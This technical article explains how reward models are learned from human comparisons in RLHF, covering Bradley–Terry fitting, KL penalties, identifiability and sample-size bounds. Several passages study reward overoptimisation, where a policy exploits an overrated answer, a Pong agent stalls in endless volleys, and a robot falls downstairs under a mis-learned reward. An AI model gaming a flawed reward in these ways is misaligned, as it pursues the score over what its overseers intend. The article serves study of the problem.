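# Learning Rewards from Human Preferences: Convergence to the Intended Reward and the Persistence of Early Errors

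## How a reward is learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. It suits goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write as a formula. Usually, people compare two outputs at a time and pick the better one, a program fits a scoring function to their choices, and a training algorithm adjusts the system until its outputs score well. This scoring function is the learned reward, which engineers call a reward model when it is a neural network. The intended reward is the scoring that the people giving feedback want the system to pursue. RLHF works to the extent that the learned reward is close to the intended reward, at least on the outputs the trained system produces.

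Comparisons are useful when nobody knows how to write a formula for the desired behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of scrambling an egg well. People could award scores instead, but the researchers found that their judges gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. The judges watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and marked one as better, both as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. After 900 such judgements, which took less than an hour, a simulated hopping robot could do repeated backflips. For text, choosing between two answers is also often far easier than writing an ideal one, as the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes.

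### From comparisons to a trained system

Training adjusts a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each output for each input. A language model is a policy because it assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a prompt. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the training sequence that became standard for language models. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, and the OpenAI team trained a language model to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per ranking, and the team fitted a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise its score under the reward model.

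The last two stages can repeat, with people comparing answers from the newest policy and the team fitting a new reward model to those comparisons. In that project, most comparisons still came from the early, imitation-trained policies. Christiano and colleagues had run the stages at the same time, so new behaviour constantly supplied new clips to compare. Repetition has since become normal. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes leading models as the product of many rounds of training that use preference data alongside tasks whose answers a program can check. Some developers also skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. The best-known such method, direct preference optimisation, keeps the same assumption about how people choose.

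### The Bradley–Terry model, forwards and backwards

That assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which also underlies chess ratings. The chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose three answers, A, B and C, have rewards 2, 1 and 0. Judges choose A over B, and B over C, 73% of the time, because the rewards in each pair differ by 1 and 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is about 0.73. They choose A over C 88% of the time. Adding 5 to all three rewards would not change these percentages, so comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the scale.

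Fitting a reward means using the formula in reverse, to infer the gap between two answers' rewards from how often each answer wins. If A wins 73 of 100 comparisons with B, the implied gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln(73/27), or about 1.0. The judges' inconsistency is useful because if they always picked A, their choices would show which answer ranks higher but not the size of the gap.

With thousands of prompts and a neural network there is no such shortcut, and the program searches for the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. In practice the program minimises the logistic loss, which for one comparison is

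$$-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$$

The loss is small when the winner has the higher score and large when it has the lower one. For the 100 comparisons above, the total loss is 69.3 if the estimated gap between A and B is 0, 58.3 if it is 1, and 66.7 if it is 2. Each comparison pushes the estimated gap up or down with a force equal to the probability the model gave to the opposite result, and the total loss is lowest where these pushes balance. At a gap of 1, the 73 wins push up with a force of 0.27 each and the 27 defeats push down with a force of 0.73 each, so they roughly cancel. A label that contradicts a confident reward model therefore moves it more than one that agrees.

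A neural network uses the same parameters to score every answer, so training it on a comparison of A and B also changes the scores of answers that nobody has compared. A reward model needs this to be useful on new prompts, but it also means that a wrong label can distort the scores of answers very different from the pair it concerns.

Bayesian updating uses the same formula but keeps a probability for each of a set of candidate rewards, rather than choosing one best reward. The starting probabilities are called the prior. After every comparison, the learner multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability it gave to the observed choice, then rescales the results to sum to one. Candidates that predicted the choices well become more probable. Christiano and colleagues cite an earlier method of this kind, published in 2012 by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, which used Bayesian inference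 to fit rewards but used only simulated feedback. Large reward models are nearly always fitted by maximum likelihood, but much of the theory is Bayesian because a prior makes it easy to state exactly what a learner believed at the start.

### Training on an imperfect score

A policy that simply maximises the learned reward will seek out whatever that reward overrates. The standard precaution is a KL penalty, a cost that keeps the trained policy close to the policy from which training started:

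$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

Here r̂ is the learned reward, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the starting policy's. If the starting policy gives an answer with probability 1/1000 and the new policy always gives it, the divergence is ln 1000, about 6.9. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e raised to r̂/β, then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

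Overoptimisation means training on a learned reward until its score rises while the intended reward falls. In the three-answer example, suppose the starting policy gives A and B equally often and C only once in a thousand times, and the reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a 4 where the true reward is 0. With β at 1, the trained policy mostly gives A, C appears about 1% of the time, and the average true reward rises from 1.50 to 1.71. With β at 0.25, C makes up more than 85% of the answers, and the average learned reward rises to 3.7 while the true one falls to 0.29.

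The error about C could easily survive in a large dataset, because C hardly ever comes up if people compare answers drawn from the starting policy. Coverage is how well the compared outcomes represent those that the trained system will produce. Training tends to worsen coverage by moving the policy towards outputs that were rare when people made the comparisons. Liu and colleagues stress that accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy on the new outputs, since the held-out comparisons also come from the old distribution of answers.

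Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human judges with a gold reward model, a larger model whose scores count as the truth, and fitted smaller reward models to its choices. One way they optimized against the learned reward was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The gold score then followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model and α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty above). The score rises until d = α/(2β) and then declines. Under reinforcement learning it also rose and fell, along a slightly different curve. A KL penalty acted like stopping training early. At any given KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it, although the researchers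 warn that this may depend on their training settings. On this evidence, the penalty limits the damage from a wrong reward but does not correct it.

The distance a policy can safely move from its starting point grows slowly with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simple case in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s. A policy that diverges by K from its starting point can gain at most s√(2K) in reward. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of that many draws should be no more than roughly s√(2 ln 2M) above the average. The lower limit applies, so the useful divergence grows only with the logarithm of M. In tests with a gold reward model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score followed √(log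 M) closely. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57% for a straight line in M. Log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is much better established than its exact form. The tests formed policies by selecting from sampled answers, not by reinforcement learning.

### Convergence, accuracy and recovery

People who ask whether a learned reward "converges" may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers can differ.

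A reward is identifiable if unlimited comparisons would single it out, and partially identifiable if they would only narrow it to a set of possible rewards. For A, B and C, unlimited comparisons would determine the differences between their rewards but not the zero point. Rewards that differ only in their zero point are equivalent, and rewards can also be equivalent in other ways. What the comparisons determine depends on which pairs people compare and whether they choose as the formula assumes. The model is misspecified if people don't choose that way, or if the true reward is outside the set that the learner considers.

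A finite dataset determines reward differences only within a margin of error. The 73 wins in 100 put the gap between A and B at 1.0, but sampling error leaves a 95% range from about 0.55 to 1.44. Ten thousand comparisons would shrink the margin to about 0.04 either way. A tolerance can also apply to behaviour, measured by policy regret, which is the intended reward lost by following the trained policy instead of the best one. Regret can be high even when the reward model is right about most answers. The reward model that misjudged only C was correct on about 999 in 1,000 of the starting policy's answers, yet training on it with a weak penalty still lost most of the available reward.

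*Does a learner that began wrongly get back on course?* The order of the data matters here as well as the amount. Consider a Bayesian learner with two equally likely candidate rewards. Under the true one, A is better than B by 1, and under the false one, A is worse by 1. An interface fault reverses the first ten labels, and all ten favour B. Each label multiplies the odds on the false candidate by e, about 2.7, which brings them to about 22,000 to 1. Later labels are recorded correctly, and 73% of them favour A. The early error delays the learner, which needs about 22 of these correct labels on average to return to even odds and a few dozen more to become nearly certain that A is better.

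If the learner instead deletes the true candidate from its list after the ten bad labels, no later label can restore it, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. The error can also persist if the list stays intact but the policy stops producing A. People then see only B and C, and comparing those two never corrects the mistake about A. Both cases are lock-in, which means that the later data the system receives never remove an early error. The definition specifies data the system receives because, in the second case, a handful of comparisons involving A would correct the error if anyone collected them.

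Concern about the persistence of early errors is as old as the modern method. Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model for Atari games before letting the policy learn from it, to make "irreversibly learning a bad policy" less likely. They did not report how often this failure would occur without the precaution. They also tested collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training. In Pong, the resulting policy sometimes avoided losing points without trying to score, which produced endless repeated volleys. The early clips had captured only part of the true reward, and collecting comparisons throughout training gave better results. The Pong run shows that poor coverage can persist when feedback stops, which is a weaker finding than an error surviving further feedback.

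### Whose reward?

All of this assumes that one consistent intended reward exists. Lambert doubts this in *The Nature of Preferences*, because preferences change with experience, sometimes within a single labelling session, and a reward model reduces their many dimensions to one number. People also differ from one another. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed about 73% of the time, and the researchers say their procedure fits the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly contractors and OpenAI staff. The target also changed within that group, since labellers were told to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Liu and colleagues treat the choice of target as an open statistical problem, with candidates that include an average over people, a separate reward for each subgroup and a personal reward for each user.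 Experiments with a gold reward model avoid this problem because a known scoring function generates every label, so the intended reward exists by construction.

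## Which rewards can be told apart with unlimited comparisons

If two rewards predict the same choices in every comparison people could make, no amount of comparison data can show which is right. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies which rewards are indistinguishable in this sense and when the difference between them matters. It assumes unlimited data and judges who choose exactly as the learner expects, so its results describe the best any algorithm could do with a given kind of feedback.

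A data source can be treated as a function f that takes a reward and returns the data that reward would produce. For noisy comparisons, the data are the probabilities of each choice. The invariance partition of f groups all possible rewards so that two rewards are in the same group exactly when they produce the same data. With unlimited data, a learner can identify the group that contains the true reward but cannot distinguish between rewards within that group.

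The purpose of the reward sorts rewards into groups as well. Let g be the function that takes a reward and returns whatever people want from it, such as the best policy. Two rewards with the same g are interchangeable for that purpose. The data are sufficient if every group that f creates fits inside a single group of g:

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

In that case f is "no more ambiguous than" g. Suppose the candidate rewards for two answers, A and B, are (2, 1), (7, 6), (3, 1) and (1, 2). Comparisons cannot tell the first two apart, because A leads by 1 in both, but they can tell each of the other two from the rest. This ambiguity is harmless when choosing the better answer, because the first three candidates all give A the higher reward. It matters for a program that releases A only if its reward exceeds 5, because A would pass under (7, 6) but not under (2, 1).

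The same relation ranks data sources by how much they reveal. Whatever an algorithm computes from the data is at least as ambiguous as the data, so a better method of fitting the data cannot separate two rewards in the same group. For a Bayesian learner, every comparison multiplies the probabilities of two such rewards by the same factor, so these comparisons never change the odds between them. If the prior or an early batch of another kind of data favoured the wrong reward, comparisons of this kind will never correct the error.

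### Single answers

Comparisons do not determine the zero point of the reward scale, and because people compare answers to the same prompt, the zero point can differ between prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt leaves all choice probabilities unchanged.

These constants usually do no harm. A language model chooses among answers to a single prompt, and the best policy under a KL penalty rescales its probabilities within each prompt, which cancels the constant. The constants matter when someone reads a score as an absolute grade. A judge may prefer one of two answers to a medical question but think both are dangerous, and the reward model can still give the preferred answer a high score. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends evaluating a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration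 and the behaviour it produces, and not by its raw scores.

Even the reward differences within a prompt are identifiable only if a chain of comparisons connects the answers. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that if the Bradley–Terry model holds, unlimited data recover the correct choice probabilities for the pairs that people compare. Suppose people compare A with B and C with D, but never compare answers across the two pairs. The data might show that A beats B by 1 and C beats D by 1, but A could still be better or worse than C by 5, so the best answer remains unknown. Comparing B with C would connect the two pairs and reveal which answer is best.

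*ResponseRank* (2025) gives the classical condition for a fixed list of items. The graph of comparisons must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. A neural reward model will score all four answers even without such a chain. The gap it estimates between A and C then depends on how the network generalises from other comparisons, and its accuracy depends on how closely those comparisons resemble one between A and C.

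The size of the gaps depends on an assumption about noise. The Bradley–Terry formula in the previous section fixes the noise level, but a more general version divides the difference in rewards by a temperature τ, which is higher when judges are less consistent. A gap of 1 with τ = 1 and a gap of 2 with τ = 2 both produce 73% agreement. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which learns weights for several reward components, removes this ambiguity by making the weights sum to one. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets the noise differ from answer to answer, but scaling all the rewards and noise levels together still leaves every choice probability unchanged. To fix this, it adds two "anchor" probabilities for each answer on its own, which together determine both the reward and the noise.

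Scaling the reward never changes which answer is best, but it changes the relative strength of a KL penalty. Doubling every learned reward has the same effect on the trained policy as halving the penalty coefficient β. The ambiguity is harmful if developers reuse a β chosen for a reward model with a different scale, but not if they tune β by looking at the resulting behaviour.

### Sequences of actions

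Rewards can differ in less obvious ways when a system, such as a robot or a game-playing program, takes many actions in a row. In the standard model, the system takes an action a in state s and moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends on the environment's dynamics. Each such step is called a transition and has its own reward R(s, a, s′). The return of a sequence of transitions is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps before that reward and γ, the discount factor, is below 1.

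Consider a robot that starts at S and must reach a goal G, where its task ends. Going directly earns 5. Going through a workshop W earns 2 on the way to W and 4 on the way from W to G. With γ = 0.9, the detour has a return of 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6, so it is the better route.

Potential shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and changes the reward to

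$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Let Φ be −10 at W and zero elsewhere. The reward for reaching W falls by 9, to −7, and the reward for leaving it rises by 10, to 14. The detour still has a return of −7 + 0.9 × 14 = 5.6. Over any sequence, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the return changes by −Φ of the first state, whatever the robot does afterwards. The best policy therefore stays the same, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999.

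When an action has an uncertain result, redistribution over next states can change the reward for each result while keeping the expected reward the same. Suppose an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability and earns 3 in the first and 1 in the second. Changing these rewards to 0 and 4 keeps the average at 2, so the same policies maximise expected return. Redistribution also allows any change to the reward of a transition that has zero probability.

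Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Doubling the robot's rewards gives returns of 10 for the direct route and 11.2 for the detour.

A zero-preserving monotonic transformation keeps the order of the rewards and leaves zero at zero, but can change the spacing between them. For example, it could turn rewards of −1, 0, 1 and 3 into −5, 0, 2 and 2.5. Unlike the other transformations, it can change the best policy. If the robot's rewards of 5, 2 and 4 become 5, 1 and 2, the detour's return falls to 2.8 and the direct route becomes better.

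### What noisy and error-free comparisons determine

Skalse and colleagues analyse judges who compare fragments, which can start anywhere and have any length, and judges who compare whole sequences from a permitted starting state. Either kind of judge may choose noisily, following the Bradley–Terry model with a known noise level, or always choose whichever has the higher return. The table gives their results. A transition is impossible if the dynamics never produce it, and unreachable if no sequence from a starting state includes it.

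| What people compare | What unlimited data leave open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments, with noise | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |
| Whole sequences, with noise | Rewards of unreachable transitions; potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state | Yes |
| Fragments, without error | Rewards of impossible transitions; positive scaling in every environment, and in some environments every zero-preserving monotonic transformation | Not always |
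| Whole sequences, without error | At least the rewards of unreachable transitions, the same potential shaping and positive scaling; the full list is unknown | Not always |
| Gambles over whole sequences, without error | Rewards of unreachable transitions, the same potential shaping and positive scaling | Yes |

Noisy comparisons between fragments determine the whole reward, including its zero point. The proof uses a judge who compares each possible transition with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. If the judge prefers a transition with probability p, that transition's reward must be ln(p/(1 − p)).

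In practice, nobody collects unlimited comparisons. In the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, judges compared clips of equal length. Adding a constant to the reward of every step changes both clips' returns equally, so these comparisons can't reveal it. But the constant can change the best policy when the length of the task varies. For example, a robot that loses 1 per step until it finds the exit should leave as quickly as possible. Adding 2 to every step makes each one worth +1, and the best policy is then never to leave. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that this failure can occur in tasks of variable length. Skalse and colleagues leave limits on fragment length to future work, so their theorem is best read as an upper bound on what comparisons of clips can reveal.

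Comparisons of whole sequences don't show how the return was earned. In the workshop example, shaping leaves the returns at 5 and 5.6, so a noisy judge still picks the detour 65% of the time. The potentials must be equal at all starting states, because a difference would show up when judges compared sequences with different starts. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) restates the result and points out that if judges see everything that happens, these comparisons determine returns up to a constant, and therefore the best policy.

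In the table, noisy judges reveal more than perfect ones because, as with single answers, only inconsistent choices show the size of a gap in reward. That size can determine which policy is best. Suppose a system can take a safe option or a gamble that gives a reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 1. The system should gamble if the safe option gives 0.8, but not if it gives 1.6. A judge who never errs ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing in both cases, so even unlimited comparisons can't distinguish them. A noisy judge prefers winning to the safe option 77% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, so enough comparisons will distinguish them.

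This advantage depends on the form of the noise. If judges erred at random in 10% of comparisons regardless of the gap, they would prefer winning 90% of the time in both cases, and the data would again contain only a ranking. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the assumed noise and on seeing each pair often enough to know its exact choice probability. Real datasets rarely repeat a pair that often, so reward models estimate the size of a gap mostly by pooling similar pairs, which requires a further assumption.

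Error-free judges can also reveal sizes if they compare gambles. A judge choosing between the safe option and a chance p of winning would be indifferent at p = 40% if the safe option is worth 0.8, and at p = 80% if it is worth 1.6. In some environments, comparing fragments reveals sizes without gambles. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment with one state and two actions, where taking the second action once is worth exactly as much as taking the first twice. With γ = 0.9, the tie between these fragments shows that the second action's reward is 1.9 times the first's, leaving only positive scaling undetermined. Other environments have no such ties or trade-offs, so the table gives a range for error-free fragments.

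### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives exact conditions for two rewards to have the same best policies, and for the stronger requirement that they rank all policies in the same order. Two rewards have the same best policies if and only if each state can be assigned a value under the second reward that the first reward's best actions attain exactly and all other actions fall short of. Two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by potential shaping, redistribution over next states and positive scaling.

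The stronger condition matters because training rarely finds the best policy. If three options have intended rewards of 3, 2 and 0 and learned rewards of 3, 0 and 2, the best option is the same under both, but a training run that ends at the second-best option under the learned reward earns an intended reward of 0. Noisy comparisons of fragments or whole sequences satisfy the stronger condition, because the only differences between rewards that they can't detect are potential shaping and changes to transitions that never occur.

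All of this holds only while the environment stays the same. If the environment changes, a transition that never occurred during training may become common, and its learned reward could be anything.

Suppose a cleaning robot is on a landing at the top of some stairs. It can turn back, which earns 3, or move forward. During training a gate blocks the stairs, so moving forward leaves the robot where it is and earns 0. The intended reward for falling down the stairs is −50, but no judge ever sees a fall, and the reward model happens to give it +5. The intended and learned rewards belong to the same group, and under both of them the robot should turn back while the gate is in place. If the gate is then removed, moving forward leads to a fall. The learned reward for falling is 5, more than the 3 for turning back, so the robot moves forward and earns 53 less in intended reward than it would by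 turning back. More comparisons with the gate in place would not have corrected this error, no matter how many were collected.

Changing γ can also lead to the wrong choice if people compared only whole sequences. In the workshop example, suppose γ drops from 0.9 to 0.8. Under the original reward, the detour is worth 5.2 and is still better than the direct route. Under the shaped reward, the detour is worth −7 + 0.8 × 14 = 4.2, so the robot takes the direct route. When potentials are larger in magnitude, smaller changes in γ can reverse the choice. With a potential of −100 at W, lowering γ to 0.89 is enough.

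### Learning from behaviour in a changed environment

The 2024 work concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner infers the reward from an expert's behaviour. Its results for transfer are worse than those for comparisons. Under all the usual models of expert behaviour, redistributing reward over next states leaves the behaviour unchanged, because the expert's choice of action depends only on the average reward over the possible next states.

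Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to move right goes straight right, up and right, or down and right, each with probability one third. One reward gives +1 for any of these moves. Another could give −1 for going straight right and +2 for each diagonal, which also averages +1. Both rewards reverse these signs for leftward moves, so experts behave identically under either one. If the floor stops being slippery, the agent always moves straight, so the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

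Comparisons would easily separate these two rewards, because a noisy judge is indifferent between a straight move and a diagonal one under the first but prefers the diagonal 95% of the time under the second. A reward learned from noisy comparisons of fragments on the slippery floor is therefore safe to use on the dry floor, since every move on the dry floor was already possible on the slippery one. The opposite change is not safe, because diagonal moves never happen on the dry floor, so comparisons there leave their rewards undetermined.

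To measure how much ambiguity demonstrations leave, Skalse and Abate define a distance between rewards that ignores shaping, redistribution and scaling. It is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and its maximum is 1. The worst-case loss, as a share of the range between the best and worst policies, is low if and only if this distance is small. If the dynamics change in even one state, the rewards that fit the demonstrations include pairs whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. The same is true after any change in γ, provided that actions affect what happens next.

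These theorems show only that transfer can fail, not that it usually does. They cover every reward that fits the data, including contrived ones like the alternating rewards on the grid. Skalse and Abate note that a learner that prefers simple rewards may do much better if the true reward is likely to be simple. The result for changed dynamics also requires rewards that depend on the next state, because redistribution is impossible if the reward depends only on the current state and action. But restricting the reward in that way would be wrong for the cleaning robot, where the same forward movement is harmless with the gate closed and disastrous with it open.

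Under the restriction, data from several environments can resolve the ambiguity. Earlier proofs showed that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can be enough. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) builds on these proofs with a learner that chooses which dynamics to get demonstrations under. It first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly requests demonstrations under the dynamics that would reveal most about the most uncertain parts of the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the expert's noise level is known, the worst loss across the available dynamics falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, at a rate that does not depend on the number of dynamics. In experiments, the method needed up to five times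 fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. For dynamics outside the available set, the guarantee includes an error that more demonstrations do not remove.

The equivalent for comparisons is to show judges the transitions that a new environment will make possible, such as simulated clips of the robot falling down the stairs. When that is impractical, a learner can keep the whole set of rewards that fit the data. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes a robust method for using such a set without first narrowing it to one reward. On the landing, a cautious method of this kind would favour turning back, because the data determine the reward for turning back but not the reward for a fall.

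## How many comparisons are enough for a given accuracy

The previous section assumed unlimited data. When data is limited, the number of comparisons needed varies greatly with what has to be accurate. People may want to know which of two answers is better, how much better it is, or whether a policy trained on the fitted reward will behave well.

### Two answers

If people compare A with B n times and A wins each comparison with probability p, the standard error of the estimated gap is approximately

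$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

The share of wins has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and a small change in that share changes the log odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much, so the log odds have a standard error of 1/√(np(1 − p)). A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, so measuring a true gap of 1 to within 0.1 takes about 1,950 comparisons. A true gap of 5 takes about 57,800, because B wins only about 390 of them and the estimate depends almost entirely on that count.

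| True gap | How often A wins | Comparisons for a majority vote to pick A with 95% probability | Comparisons to measure the gap to within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 1,080 | about 1,540 |
| 1 | 73% | 11 | about 1,950 |
| 3 | 95% | 1 | about 8,500 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1 | about 57,800 |

When two answers differ greatly in reward, it is easy to tell which is better but hard to measure how much better. This matters little if the goal is only to pick an answer, since most wrong picks will be between nearly equal answers and will lose little reward. The size of the difference matters when training balances reward against a KL penalty, or when a system has to choose between a safe option and a gamble.

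Sometimes the data give no finite estimate. With a true gap of 5, A wins all of the first 100 comparisons about half the time. When that happens, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated gap grows, so no finite gap fits best. Lester Ford gave the general condition for a finite estimate in 1957: however one divides the answers into two groups, each group must contain an answer that has beaten at least one answer in the other. Equivalently, a chain of recorded wins must lead from any answer to any other.

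Most preference datasets fail Ford's condition because a typical answer appears in only one or a few comparisons. Sharing parameters across answers helps but does not always solve the problem. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting a reward that is a weighted sum of features amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Logistic regression has no finite solution if some set of weights predicts every label correctly. Such weights exist whenever the feature differences are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as comparisons. Developers still get finite scores because they limit the size of the weights or stop training early, so the learned gap for a lopsided pair partly reflects those settings.

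### From likelihood to reward error

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on the error of a learner that picks the candidate reward with the highest likelihood from a finite list of N. The bound holds when the true reward is on the list, every candidate scores answers between 0 and 1, and people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model.

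Consider one false candidate and one comparison. Under the true reward, A wins with probability p, and under the false one, with probability q. Once the result is known, divide the probability that the false candidate gave it by the probability that the true one gave it, and take the square root. Averaged over the two possible results, this number is

$$\sqrt{pq} + \sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}$$

The average is 1 if p = q and less than 1 if they differ. For p = 0.73 and q = 0.5, it is about 0.971. Averages for independent comparisons multiply, so after 100 such comparisons the average is about 0.054. The false candidate fits the data at least as well as the true one only if the number is 1 or more. The chance that a positive number reaches 1 is at most its average, so the learner has at most about a 5% chance of preferring this candidate to the truth.

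A longer list gives more false candidates a chance to fit well by luck. If δ is the accepted probability of failure, it is enough to bring the chance for each candidate below δ/N. The average for a single comparison is never more than e raised to −(p − q)²/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted choice probabilities p̂ᵢ therefore satisfy

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat p_i - p_i)^2 \le \frac{2\ln(N/\delta)}{n}$$

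What remains is to convert errors in probability into errors in reward. The logistic function is steepest at a gap of 0 and flattens as the gap grows. With rewards between 0 and 1, no gap exceeds 1, and the slope is always at least 1/(2e), or about 0.18. An error in a reward difference is therefore at most 2e times the error in the choice probability. Writing Δᵢ for the true reward difference in comparison i and squaring both sides gives

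$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat\Delta_i - \Delta_i)^2 \le \frac{2(2e)^2\ln(N/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million candidates and a 5% chance of failure, this guarantees a root-mean-square error of 0.1 after about 100,000 comparisons.

The constants printed in the paper are too small. Lemma 5 multiplies by 2e when it should multiply by (2e)², because the slope is squared, and Lemma 3 omits the factor of 2 that comes from taking a square root of the likelihood ratio. With the printed constants, about 9,100 comparisons seem to be enough. Correcting Lemma 5 alone raises the number to about 50,000, and correcting both lemmas raises it to 100,000. Neither mistake affects how fast the error falls as data accumulate.

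This number is sufficient but may be far more than a learner needs, because the proof covers even the least favourable list of candidates. The guarantee applies only to the pairs that people compared, and extending it to new pairs from the same source roughly doubles the number required. The requirement grows slowly with the length of the list, rising by about 82% when the list goes from a million candidates to a trillion. Accuracy has a larger effect, since halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

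### The range of rewards

Limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 is a strong assumption because it means the best answer beats the worst at most 73% of the time. If the range is R, the logistic curve has a slope of about e⁻ᴿ at its flattest, and the square of that slope is in the denominator of the bound. At a range of 5, the guarantee for a million candidates requires about 76 million comparisons.

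Part of that increase comes from the proof, which treats an error of half a percentage point in a choice probability as equally hard to detect at every probability, although it is much easier to detect near 99% than near 50%. For two answers, raising the gap from 1 to 5 multiplied the requirement by only 30, whereas the general bound grows by a factor of about 760. The growth is still exponential in both calculations.

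Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, argue that large reward ranges are common in practice, for example when a question has one correct answer and people almost always prefer it. They also trace the problem to the choice of which answer the others are compared with. If two good answers have rewards 5 and 6 higher than a poor one, people prefer them to it 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, so comparisons with the poor answer barely distinguish them. If the two good answers were compared directly, people would prefer the better one 73% of the time.

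The method replaces the opponent with a better one as the policy improves, and its data requirement grows with the reward range R as R⁷ instead of exponentially. Earlier researchers had conjectured that exponential growth might be unavoidable, and this result shows that it is not. The practical gain is harder to judge from the bound. Ignoring constants, R⁷ is smaller than eᴿ only for ranges above about 21, where the worse answer would win about once in a billion comparisons.

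### Which pairs people compare

A neural network can represent infinitely many rewards, so the bound for a finite list does not apply to it directly. Theorists often study a simpler case in which the reward is a weighted sum of d features. In a language model, these features could be the numbers in its last layer, of which the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 4,096. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that with probability at least 1 − δ, the root-mean-square error in reward differences over the compared pairs is at most

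$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

C is a constant that does not depend on n. If C were 1, reaching an error of 0.1 with 4,096 features would take about 410,000 comparisons. The result assumes that the features stay fixed and only the weights change, whereas developers usually train the whole network.

The same bound holds when people rank several answers and the program splits each ranking into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did. But n then counts rankings, not pairs, because all the pairs from one ranking come from a single judgement. Splitting also wastes some information. Zhu and colleagues prove that fitting the probability of the whole ranking gives a less variable estimate when the dataset is large.

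No algorithm can beat the 1/√n rate in general. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove that when d items each have their own score, any method has a mean squared error of at least a constant times d/n for some set of scores. They also prove that maximum likelihood achieves this rate. The constants depend on the range of scores, and the error has no upper limit if the range is unbounded.

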